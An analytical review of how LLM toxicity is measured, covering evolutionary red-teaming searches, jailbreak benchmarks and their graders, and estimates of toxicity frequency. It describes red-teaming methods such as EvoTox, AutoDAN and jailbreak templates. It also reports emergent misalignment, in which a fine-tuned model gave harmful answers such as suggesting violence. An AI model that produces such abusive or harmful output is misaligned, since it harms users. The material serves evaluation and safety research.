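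Averaging the scores of several replies to each prompt during the search would make noise less likely to put prompts in the wrong order. *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) describes this approach, which is standard for evolution strategies. But with ten replies per prompt, EvoTox's 50 tests would cover only five prompts, or a single generation of rewrites.

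Another option is to score the parent again in each generation. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) calls this re-evaluation, and calls reusing the old score single evaluation. Re-evaluation would remove EvoTox parents that scored high by luck, but it can also make a search worse. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that simple search methods on a mathematical benchmark can tolerate much more noise when they keep the old scores. With re-evaluation, a worse child can easily replace a good parent that happens to score badly. If the search keeps an old score that is too high, it can usually find a nearby candidate whose true score is that high.

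That last step may not hold for toxicity, because a very lucky reply could score higher than the true mean of every similar prompt. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more careful scoring during a search is worth the extra computation. Generating fresh replies at the end takes comparatively little, since testing 20 prompts 30 times each requires 600 replies, fewer than one run of ToxSearch.

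### What people thought of EvoTox's finds

The best evidence that a toxicity search finds real toxicity comes from the human ratings of EvoTox. Corbo and colleagues drew 30 evolved prompts at random from the last generations of their runs. They took the replies to these prompts from the archives, along with the replies to the 30 seed prompts from which they had evolved. They split the 60 replies between two surveys, each with 15 raters and an equal number of seed and evolved replies in random order.

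The raters were psychologists and psychotherapists with 2 to 25 years of experience. Their ratings averaged 1.6 out of 5 for replies to seed prompts and 4.5 for replies to evolved ones. The effect size was 0.99, so evolved replies were almost always rated higher than seed replies. Over-optimisation alone can't explain such a large difference, because the raters did not see the classifier's scores.

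The raters agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 in one survey and 0.43 in the other. This measure treats the five ratings as unrelated categories, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as much as one between 1 and 5. The raters probably agreed more about which replies were toxic than these figures suggest.

The study has several limits:

- The 30 evolved replies represent fewer than 1 percent of the 4,400 EvoTox runs in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't break down the ratings by target model.
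- All the raters were Western European. Corbo and colleagues wanted to reduce cultural variation, and they don't generalise the result to other groups.
- The raters judged the replies that had earned the prompts their scores. Their ratings confirm that those replies were toxic, but don't show how often the same prompts would draw another toxic reply.
- Nobody rated replies to jailbreak prompts. The paper's introduction says that people found EvoTox's replies more toxic than those from "the baseline methods", but the survey compared them only with replies to the seeds.

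### Why are the scores so low?

The ratings make the classifier's scores harder to interpret. EvoTox's scores level off at about 0.35, below the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5, but the raters placed the average evolved reply between "very toxic" and "extremely toxic".

ToxSearch's scores are low too. The 437 elite prompts from its ten runs scored between 0.28 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.342 and a standard deviation of 0.050. With that mean and standard deviation, no more than about 9 percent can have scored above 0.5, whatever the shape of the distribution. ToxSearch defines elites relative to the best score so far, so an "elite" prompt can be one whose reply most researchers would class as non-toxic. Shelar and Desell's later version with species reached about 0.7 in its best groups, so higher scores are possible.

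The simplest explanation is that many of the high-scoring replies are not toxic. Safety training may have worked well enough that the searches mostly found mildly rude replies, civil discussions of racism and replies that scored high by chance. The published ToxSearch results don't rule this out, because nobody has rated its replies.

This explanation doesn't work for EvoTox unless its raters were badly mistaken. The classifier may instead have underrated the replies' toxicity. Chatbots tend to write formal, orderly prose even when the content is bigoted, and Perspective API is poor at detecting prejudice expressed without slurs or insults.

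The raters may also have been judging something broader than rudeness. Corbo and colleagues recruited them to decide whether replies contained harmful content, and the survey asked about "perceived toxicity" without giving Perspective API's definition. A calm explanation of how to humiliate a colleague could reasonably get a 5 from a psychotherapist rating harm and a low score from the classifier, which measures rudeness.

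The rated replies may also have scored well above 0.35, which was only an average from preliminary runs. Corbo and colleagues could largely settle the question by publishing the classifier's score for each of the 60 replies. If the evolved replies scored around 0.35, the classifier is missing much of what people object to, and a search that depends on it is probably discarding other toxic replies. Until those scores are published, the human ratings are better evidence than the classifier's scores about the replies EvoTox found, and ToxSearch's scores are weak evidence of toxicity.

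### Checks that make a find credible

A high score found by search is much more credible if the prompt repeatedly draws toxic replies, a second classifier also rates them as toxic, and people confirm the result. Testers should sample new replies first because this takes little effort and shows which prompts work reliably. A prompt that fails this check may still have drawn one very toxic reply, which testers should report as a single event.

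The second classifier should score the fresh replies, and it needs to be substantially different from the first. Detoxify was trained on labels released by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective API, so the two may share many errors. Language models used as judges can also share errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge classified 54 percent of replies correctly overall, but only 17 percent of those that the other three judges all got wrong. If its errors had been independent of theirs, the two figures would have been about the same. For some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with people. Agreement between two classifiers is therefore useful evidence, but it can't replace human ratings.

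Human raters should see the prompt as well as the reply, so that they can recognise a joke the prompt asked for or a "yes" that agrees with something hateful, but they shouldn't know the score or which method produced the prompt. They should also rate replies to the seed prompts, to check whether the search made replies more toxic, and replies to rewrites that the search didn't select, to check whether selection helped.

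Instructions for raters need to be written carefully. Welbl and colleagues found that theirs left several cases unclear, including satire, quotations of toxic text, neutral reports of crimes, and rudeness towards hateful groups. A search can easily produce many such replies, and the result would then depend on how each rater interpreted the instructions.

Reading toxic text can also affect annotators' well-being. In regular surveys during the same study, more than 60 percent said at least once that the work affected them more than similar tasks without toxic language. Welbl and colleagues let annotators opt out or switch to other work, and limited texts that scored above 0.5 to at most 30 percent of the total. Testers can further reduce the burden by using fresh samples and a second classifier to remove weak finds before anyone reads them.

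## Do the two kinds of test give different results on the same model?

The two kinds of test can give very different results on the same model. In Corbo and colleagues' experiments, AutoDAN drew the fewest refusals, but the replies to its prompts were much less toxic than the replies to EvoTox's. A cleaner comparison would be to run both kinds of test on many models and check whether the models that insult people most are also the easiest to jailbreak, but most of the evidence is less direct.

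### EvoTox against jailbreak prompts

Corbo and colleagues compared EvoTox with four kinds of jailbreak test. One used prompts from the AdvBench dataset, and another used MaliciousInstruct, a dataset of 100 instructions covering ten malicious intents, such as cyberbullying and psychological manipulation. The third used the 80 jailbreak templates, and the fourth used AutoDAN. The researchers gave every method the same number of tests per session and compared the highest toxicity scores from 100 sessions of each.

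Every version of EvoTox beat every jailbreak method on every pairing of target and generator where both ran. The effect sizes were all above 0.9, and the largest was 0.99.

On some pairings, however, the templates' highest single score was above EvoTox's. This is compatible with the effect sizes. In an invented example, if all 100 EvoTox sessions ended at 0.50, while 95 template sessions ended at 0.20 and five at 0.90, EvoTox would score higher in 95 percent of the comparisons, but the templates would have the highest score. A tester looking for the worst reply a model can give would learn more from the templates, but EvoTox would be the better choice for a method that works nearly every time.

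The methods rank differently by refusal rate. AutoDAN drew the fewest refusals, followed by EvoTox, which generally drew fewer than the templates and datasets did. The basic version of EvoTox usually drew fewer refusals than the other versions, and giving the generator more context sometimes raised the refusal rate slightly. Llama 3 refused more often than the other target models with every method.

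### Is the comparison fair?

EvoTox and AutoDAN each did better on the measure it was designed to improve. The researchers measured toxicity with the classifier that guides EvoTox's search and counted refusals with AutoDAN's list of refusal phrases. The results confirm that both searches work as intended, but they are weak evidence that either is the better test overall.

Jailbreak prompts are also at a disadvantage when a toxicity classifier grades the replies, because polite instructions for a crime get a low score, while EvoTox's generator is designed to elicit offensive replies. AdvBench may have been an especially weak comparison. Corbo and colleagues describe it as 1,000 harmful behaviours, but only half of the entries are requests. The rest are strings for a model to output, which would make no particular request if sent as prompts.

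Testers could separate the effect of the method from that of the request by putting requests for insulting or hateful text into the jailbreak templates and comparing the results with EvoTox's. They could also grade the replies to EvoTox's prompts as jailbreak testers would, by checking whether each reply gives the help sought in the original harmful question. EvoTox might do badly on this measure because its search can drift away from that question.

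The refusal rates are also imprecise. The program counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so it includes apologies followed by full instructions and misses polite changes of subject. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses a similar list of phrases but also uses Llama Guard 2 to score whether the reply is harmful.

Without a second score, AutoDAN's low refusal rate shows only that the replies lacked the stock refusal phrases. A search that selects against those phrases may find replies that avoid them but still don't answer the request, just as a toxicity search may find civil replies that the classifier scores as more toxic than they are.

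### The resilience gap

AILuminate's jailbreak benchmark comes closer to a controlled comparison because it uses the same requests and the same grader with and without an attack. MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics that develops benchmarks, released version 0.5 as a draft in October 2025 (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*).

The test starts with 1,200 plain prompts in 12 hazard categories, including hate, violent crime and privacy. A language model reads each prompt with the target's reply and judges whether the reply is harmful. A program then rewrites every prompt with each of a set of jailbreak tactics, and the same judge compares the new replies with the original prompts. The main result is the resilience gap:

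resilience gap = safe replies without an attack (%) − safe replies under attack (%)

MLCommons gives the example of a system that replies safely to 80 percent of plain prompts but only 60 percent of rewritten ones. With ten tactics, that would be 960 safe replies to the 1,200 plain prompts and 7,200 to the 12,000 rewritten ones. The share of harmful replies would double, from 20 to 40 percent. A system that falls from 95 to 75 percent safe replies has the same gap of 20 percentage points, but its share of harmful replies increases fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent.

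A system can have a gap of zero because it always gives harmful replies, so an attack can't make it worse, or because it refuses everything, in which case it would get a perfect safety score on the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that accounts for excessive refusal by measuring how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with an adversarial test, so readers would need to see the adversarial results separately to tell how much the attacks matter.

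### Results for 39 systems

Goel and colleagues tested 39 systems with public weights and published the results without naming the systems. The table gives average scores for seven of the 12 hazards and for all 12 together. Because of rounding, some gaps are off by 0.1 from what you would get by subtracting the scores shown.

| Hazard | Safe replies without an attack (%) | Safe replies under attack (%) | Gap (points) |
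|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9 | 63.2 | 25.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9 | 56.4 | 23.5 |
| Defamation | 81.8 | 58.5 | 23.3 |
| Privacy | 85.2 | 63.8 | 21.3 |
| Violent crimes | 75.2 | 55.9 | 19.3 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9 | 58.7 | 15.3 |
| Sexual content | 59.3 | 52.9 | 6.4 |
| All 12 hazards | 79.9 | 60.1 | 19.8 |

Hate, the category closest to toxicity, had the largest gap between plain prompts and attacks. The systems' harmful replies rose from 11 to 37 percent, more than threefold, while across all hazards they doubled. A developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that hate was the best-protected category, but it ranked fourth under attack.

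All 39 systems scored lower under attack, and 35 dropped in grade, 29 by one grade and six by two. MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, puts the boundary between "Good" and "Fair" at 23.1 percent harmful replies and between "Fair" and "Poor" at 46.3 percent. A system with average results would therefore fall from "Good", with 20 percent harmful replies, to "Fair", with 40 percent.

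The size of the gap depends heavily on which tactics are used. All but one lowered at least one system's score by more than 30 points, but the weakest had almost no effect on the average. The benchmark weights all tactics equally, so adding weak ones makes every system look more resilient. A real attacker could use whichever tactic worked best on a particular model, and Goel and colleagues say their grades do not measure risk.

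### Grading errors under attack

Part of the gap may come from the judge. Goel and colleagues checked it against 921 labelled items, which they had altered with the attack tactics. It missed 17.1 percent of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of the safe ones. If t is the true share of harmful replies, the share that such a judge flags is

0.829t + 0.297(1 − t).

When the 39 systems were under attack, the judge flagged 39.9 percent of their replies, but the formula puts the harmful share at only about 19 percent. Without an attack, the judge flagged 20.1 percent. That is lower than the formula allows, because a judge with these error rates would flag 29.7 percent of replies even if all of them were safe. The judge must therefore have a lower false-alarm rate on replies to plain prompts than on the altered items.

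If attacks make the judge raise more false alarms, the measured gap will be larger than the true gap, even with the same judge throughout. The size of this effect is uncertain because the 921 items may not resemble the 39 systems' replies. Goel and colleagues consider the judge too inaccurate for a full release but its results stable enough to grade systems. Comparisons between systems under the same attacks are probably more reliable than the 20-point average.

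### How far the baseline measures toxicity

The resilience gap mainly shows how much a model's safety depends on the way a user presents a harmful request. It is not the difference between a toxicity test and a jailbreak test, because AILuminate's baseline also covers intellectual property, privacy and specialised advice, where a harmful reply can be polite. The baseline prompts are also meant to draw harmful replies, so they don't measure how often a model insults someone who asks an ordinary question.

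The hate results show that jailbreak prompts can make hateful replies much more common. But the experiment with joyful models described earlier shows that a model can be easier to jailbreak without being more toxic.

### Models that become abusive without refusing less

Fine-tuning can make a model both more abusive and less likely to refuse, but the two changes don't always occur together. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly.

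Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues distinguish it from the loss of refusals that fine-tuning can also cause. A model that has stopped refusing complies with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model may also respond harmfully to harmless ones.

Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning, including abusive and toxic content. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the change is

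Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A rise from 10 to 28 percent, for example, gives 0.18/0.90, or 0.20. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, and the table shows averages over the datasets. The third column covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and the last shows the change in the refusal rate in percentage points.

| Model | Change in abusive content (Δ) | Change in help with such dangers (Δ) | Change in refusals (points) |
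|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.644 | 0.176 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.311 | 0.080 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.191 | 0.053 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.178 | 0.036 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.173 | 0.035 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.162 | 0.024 | +3.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.046 | 0.000 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

After fine-tuning, both Gemma 3 models became more abusive even though they refused slightly more often. Someone who tracked only their refusal rates might have concluded that they had become safer. The two measures are still related, since the two models that became most abusive also had the largest drops in refusal rate. In every model that became more abusive, abusive content increased more than help with weapons and similar dangers, so a toxicity test would have detected the effect of fine-tuning more easily than a test for such help.

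The refusal figures appear to cover all eight kinds of prompt, so more refusals of harmless questions could hide fewer refusals of harmful ones. Some of the increase in abusive content may come from models complying with requests for it, since the prompts are designed to draw it out. But the prompts alone can't explain the increase, because models fine-tuned on the same questions with good answers hardly changed.

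A broad test of misalignment can still indicate toxicity fairly well. Scores on the eight questions researchers usually ask to detect emergent misalignment accounted for 76 percent of the variation in abusive content, but only 28 percent in deception. Models with the same score often differed substantially in at least one behaviour.

Emergent misalignment may also be less stable than the first experiments suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few examples of good behaviour seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but that this was largely because the training responses differed in length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could make the models misaligned again. These experiments show that toxicity and refusals can change separately, but not how often this happens in released models.

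### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

Refusals may be a poor guide to other behaviour because models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token, at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the full prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens.

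At the end of the request, the model's hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. The states for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the full prompt, the states grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse, so those for harmful requests that it answered resembled those for harmless requests that it accepted.

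The researchers then tested whether these patterns affect the model's answers. They subtracted the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction. They added this direction to the hidden states of harmless requests and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. Its answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". When they used a direction associated with refusal instead, the answer generally remained "No".

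The result for harmfulness is the more convincing part of this experiment. In the comments on the researchers' LessWrong post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by producing words associated with refusal. If it only makes "No" more likely, the unchanged answer is weak evidence of how the model represents harm. The change to "Certainly" is much harder to explain this way, because making refusal words more likely would have made that change less likely.

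In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in five model families. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its harmfulness signal. With Qwen2, a detector based on this signal recognised 75 percent of the persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3.

A successful jailbreak therefore doesn't show that the model failed to recognise a harmful request. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't be used to distinguish a failure to recognise harm from a failure to act on it. A failure to recognise harm calls for more or better safety data, while a failure to act on it calls for repairing how the model uses what it has recognised.

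According to the LessWrong post, this separation might also help explain emergent misalignment. The researchers found that the harmfulness direction varies between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals in one area could therefore weaken them in others. This could account for some of the changes in Ministral and Llama, but it doesn't fit the Gemma 3 models well, which became more abusive without refusing less on average.

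The harmfulness signal is about the user's request, while a toxicity score rates the model's reply. If a student asks Gemini about the problems of old age, the model can correctly represent the question as harmless and still reply with an insult. To predict that insult from hidden states, researchers would need to look for signs of toxic language as the model writes its answer.

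## What does a search result say about ordinary use and about other models?

A developer may want to know how often users get toxic replies, or how toxic a reply someone could get by trying hard. Let u(x) be the share of user messages that consist of prompt x, and p(x) the chance of a toxic reply to it. The frequency of toxic replies is

Σ u(x) p(x)

summed over all prompts. The worst case depends only on the largest p(x), however rarely anyone sends that prompt.

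A search selects prompts for high toxicity scores and ignores u(x), how often prompt x comes up in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds a prompt that draws an insult half the time, but only one message in ten million resembles it. That prompt accounts for one insult in every 20 million messages. Suppose also that a common kind of homework question makes up 1 percent of messages and draws an insult once in 100,000 replies. It accounts for one insult in every 10 million messages, twice as many. The search would almost certainly drop the homework question, because nearly every reply to it scores close to zero.

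The share of toxic replies within a search doesn't show how often the target model produces toxic text in ordinary use either, because that share rises as the search gets better at choosing prompts, even though the model stays the same.

### What a failed search shows

A search that finds no toxic replies shows only that one generator, starting from certain seeds, elicited none that one classifier flagged within a certain number of tests. The target model may rarely produce toxic text, but the generator may also have refused to write provocative questions, or the classifier may have missed politely worded bigotry. The result is stronger evidence that the target rarely produces toxic text if the same search, with the same number of tests, found toxic replies from similar models.

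A random sample of real messages is better than a search for estimating how often a model gives toxic replies in ordinary use. If 1,000 randomly chosen messages draw no toxic replies, the true rate is below about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. A search can't provide this upper limit because it doesn't choose its prompts at random.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures in the company's tests for misaligned behaviour does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also reports one kind of jailbreak test in a way that toxicity testers could copy. It gives the model's success rate for different numbers of attempts, where the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. Such a curve shows how much effort went into an unsuccessful search and whether more effort was still producing more failures by the model.

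### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

Researchers have usually estimated how often models produce toxic text by giving them a fixed set of prompts. For RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They chose 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale and split each sentence in two, using the first half as a prompt for a model to continue. Toxic sentences are much rarer online than in this sample, so even a fixed set of prompts taken from real text doesn't show how often models produce toxic text in ordinary use.

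Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt and reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, the toxicity probability was 87 percent with toxic prompts and 50 percent with non-toxic ones. For GPT-2, it was 88 and 48 percent.

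Both measures are partly about the worst case, because they depend on the most toxic of 25 tries. If every reply to a prompt has the same chance r of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 is

1 − (1 − r)²⁵.

A toxicity probability of 48 percent therefore corresponds to about 2.6 percent of replies being toxic if all prompts are equally risky, and to a higher percentage if some are riskier than others. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) counts single replies and found that 4.2 percent of GPT-2's scored above 0.5. A model can thus produce at least one toxic reply to about half of harmless prompts under repeated sampling, even if only a few percent of its replies are toxic.

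These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 had no safety training, and later versions of Perspective API label many of the prompts differently.

### Newer figures on fixed prompts

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested seven open models on toxic and non-toxic prompts from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that draws on RealToxicityPrompts. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a toxicity probability of 98.8 percent with toxic prompts and 20.3 percent with non-toxic ones. For the version trained to follow instructions, the figures were 62.8 and 2.6 percent. The training reduced toxicity by a much larger proportion with non-toxic prompts than with toxic ones.

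The paper describes toxicity probability as the average toxicity score, written as a percentage. That can't be right, because the ordinary Llama model's average toxicity with toxic prompts would then be higher than its expected maximum toxicity, which was 0.84. The figures make more sense as the share of prompts with at least one toxic reply.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) report a much lower rate in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. They ran the first 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts prompts 100 times each through OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and a classifier labeled 0.6 percent of the replies toxic. Most prompts never produced a toxic reply, but a few often did. One unfinished sentence about Donald Trump's associates led Llama 3.1 8B to produce toxic text in 27 of 100 runs.

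Goethals and colleagues attribute the low rate to developers training models to prevent toxic output. But the paper links to the base versions of both models, which have not had that training. If they used those versions, the 0.6 percent is weak evidence about chatbots, and the difference from older results must have other causes, such as the choice of classifier.

Prompts that researchers choose to be difficult produce far higher rates of toxic text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, as a "stress" test for four models trained to follow instructions. Between 33.7 and 39.5 percent of the models' replies were toxic.

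### Estimates from real conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring frequency. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations with an older model, GPT-5.5, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. It then used an automatic grader to check the rewritten replies for disallowed content. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy.

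OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. The model produced disallowed output in 1.8 percent of cases in a combined category of hate and harassment, about 200 times the estimated rate for harassment in ordinary conversations. The ratio is rough because the two categories are not identical, but it shows that a failure rate on hard prompts is a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI warns that its error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic, and repeats the warning for GPT-6 Astra.

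The estimate covers only users who let OpenAI use their data, and it leaves out conversations with images or sound. The grader may be imprecise for rare behaviour. When OpenAI used the method to reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and errors were larger in the rarer categories. A violation of a harassment policy could also be a message that the user wanted to send to someone else, rather than an insult to the user.

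Violations this rare are hard to find by random sampling. A sample of 1,000 conversations would have about an 8 percent chance of containing one, and a tester would need about 35,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance. But at the same rate, a service that sends 100 million replies a day would produce about 8,600 violations a day. A search can find examples with far fewer tests, which is the best reason to run one even when the frequency is known.

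| Source | Model | Prompts | What the percentage counts | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-3 | Non-toxic web text | Prompts with a toxic reply in 25 tries | 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Toxic web text | Probably prompts with at least one toxic reply | 62.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Non-toxic web text | Probably prompts with at least one toxic reply | 2.6 |
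| *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | ToxiGen | Toxic replies | 39.5 |
| Goethals and colleagues | OLMo-2 1B | Web text, toxic and non-toxic | Toxic replies | 0.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Past ChatGPT conversations | Replies that violate the harassment policy | 0.0086 |

Three of the rows are for the same model, with results from 2.6 to 62.8 percent depending on the prompts and the measure, so a model's toxicity rate means little unless both are reported with it.

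### Would anyone send these prompts?

The evidence that EvoTox's prompts resemble natural conversation comes from perplexity and human ratings. If a language model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the text's perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 100 would have a perplexity of 100. EvoTox's developers calculated perplexity with a simple model trained only on novels, because a large language model is also trained on slang and program code and might give odd text a low perplexity.

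The low perplexity of EvoTox's prompts shows that they resemble sentences in novels. Many real messages to chatbots would probably have higher perplexity than EvoTox's tidy questions, because they contain typing errors, fragments and pasted text.

The table gives the full results of the fluency study with 81 people. A positive number favours the first method.

| Comparison | Average preference | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
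|---|---|---|
| EvoTox and plain questions | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| EvoTox and jailbreak templates | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| EvoTox and AutoDAN | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Plain questions and jailbreak templates | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Plain questions and AutoDAN | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Human raters found EvoTox's prompts slightly less fluent than the questions it started from, and they found even those questions only slightly more fluent than AutoDAN's prompts. Each comparison used only ten pairs of prompts, so the results depend heavily on which prompts the researchers happened to draw. The raters also came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and about three quarters had an advanced level of English.

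The raters judged how easily they could read and understand each prompt, but nobody asked them whether they would send it or had ever sent anything like it. To estimate u(x), a tester would need to search a service's logs for similar messages, which outside researchers usually can't do.

Users who ask about the same subject may not use the words that triggered the toxic reply. Goethals and colleagues replaced words in toxic prompts with underscores to see which ones mattered. One sentence opening, about a news site that had praised the Confederate flag, drew toxic text from Llama 3.1 8B in 9 of 100 runs. Hiding the word "Under" at the start reduced this to 0 of 100. This example probably exaggerates the effect, because the method reports the words whose removal made the most difference and because a row of underscores is itself unusual. Testers could check whether a result depends on exact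 wording by writing 20 ordinary rewordings of the prompt and reporting how many also draw toxic replies.

### Harmless questions that draw toxic replies

Some non-toxic prompts written by real people get toxic replies from chatbots. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent posts from Reddit and 4chan's politics board to two open chatbots, a small version of BlenderBot and a model trained on Twitter conversations. They scored the posts and replies for toxicity with Perspective API, using a threshold of 0.5.

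About 8 percent of BlenderBot's replies to the 4chan posts were toxic. In 5.21 percent of all exchanges, a non-toxic post received a toxic reply, and in 3.17 percent both the post and the reply were toxic. For the Twitter model, the figures were 2.68 and 4.30 percent. The paper's text gives 5.21 and 2.68 percent as shares of the toxic replies, but its table shows that they are shares of all exchanges. About 62 percent of BlenderBot's toxic replies were to non-toxic posts.

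BlenderBot gave a toxic reply to about 7 percent of the non-toxic posts and 11 percent of the toxic ones. The non-toxic posts still received more of the toxic replies because there were more of them, which is how u(x) affects frequency. With Reddit posts, pairs of a non-toxic post and a toxic reply made up only 0.45 to 1.46 percent of exchanges.

Many of the provocative posts were questions, often about race, gender or politics. Some were quite bland, such as one asking what a television programme had meant by something. Others were harmless only by the classifier's standard. For example, one that assumed the chatbot hated a particular country scored 0.46, just below the threshold, though most people would call it a leading question.

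Si and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on the non-toxic posts that had drawn toxic replies and used it to write 3,000 new questions. When the generator was trained on the Twitter model's failures, that model gave a toxic reply to a non-toxic question in 23.47 percent of exchanges. They also tried the same questions on three chatbots that had not been used in the training.

| Chatbot | Generated questions (%) | Ordinary conversation (%) | Questions by human adversaries (%) |
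|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, medium | 3.27 | 0.71 | 2.01 |
| BlenderBot, large | 6.67 | 0.71 | 3.50 |
| DialoGPT | 8.27 | 0.00 | 1.69 |

The measure puts the human adversaries at a disadvantage because it doesn't count toxic replies to toxic questions, and people told to provoke a chatbot write many toxic questions. But a second classifier, which judged all replies regardless of the question, also found more unsafe replies to the generated questions, 1.7 to 2.9 times as many as to the human ones. The generated questions therefore exploited weaknesses that several chatbots shared.

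The experiment is good evidence that harmlessly worded prompts can get uncivil replies. But these chatbots had learned from online conversations and had much less safety training than current ones, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often this happens in 2026.

### ToxSearch's prompts on six other models

Shelar and Desell tested whether prompts evolved against Llama 3.1 8B also work on other models. They sent the 437 elite prompts from ToxSearch's ten original runs once to each of six other models. The table's last column gives the percentage of replies that a program classed as refusals by matching stock phrases.

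| Target model | Mean toxicity | Fall from the original model (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (original) | 0.342 | – | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 30 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 39 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 44 | 25.6 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 45 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 45 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 54 | 43.9 |

In the paper's figures, Qwen and Mistral kept the highest scores when the prompts were transferred, and Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest. The abstract describes this correctly, but the introduction and conclusion say that the prompts transferred most strongly within the Llama family. One passage also gives both small Llama models the same name, though a later passage makes clear that the 3B model had the lowest mean.

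Part of the fall in toxicity is probably due to luck inflating the original model's selected scores, since the other models' scores were not selected in this way. Using the average score of new replies from Llama 3.1 8B would make the comparison fairer.

Shelar and Desell also did not report how the new models reply to the 100 seed questions, so the results can't show how much the evolution helped on those models. If Qwen's replies to the seeds also averaged 0.24, the gains from evolution would not have transferred to it at all. The six models' highest scores ranged from 0.399 to 0.543, so at least one model gave no reply that reached the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5.

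Refusals may explain most of the small Llama models' resistance. Shelar and Desell suggest that these models both refused more often and gave less toxic answers when they did reply. But if refusals scored 0.05 on average, the remaining replies from both Llama 3.2 models would average about 0.24, the same as Qwen's. If refusals scored higher, perhaps because they repeated offensive words from the question, the other replies would average below 0.24. The low overall means show that these models often declined, but we would need separate averages for refusals and answers to know how toxic the answers were.

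The table is also a poor way to rank the seven models, because the search selected prompts for their effect on Llama 3.1 8B, so that model was bound to look worst. OpenAI makes the same point in the GPT-6 Astra card about its jailbreak tests, which used prompts that attackers had designed to beat earlier models. Those earlier models did worse on the tests. A fairer comparison would run a separate search of the same size against each model, then test every model on the prompts from all the searches.

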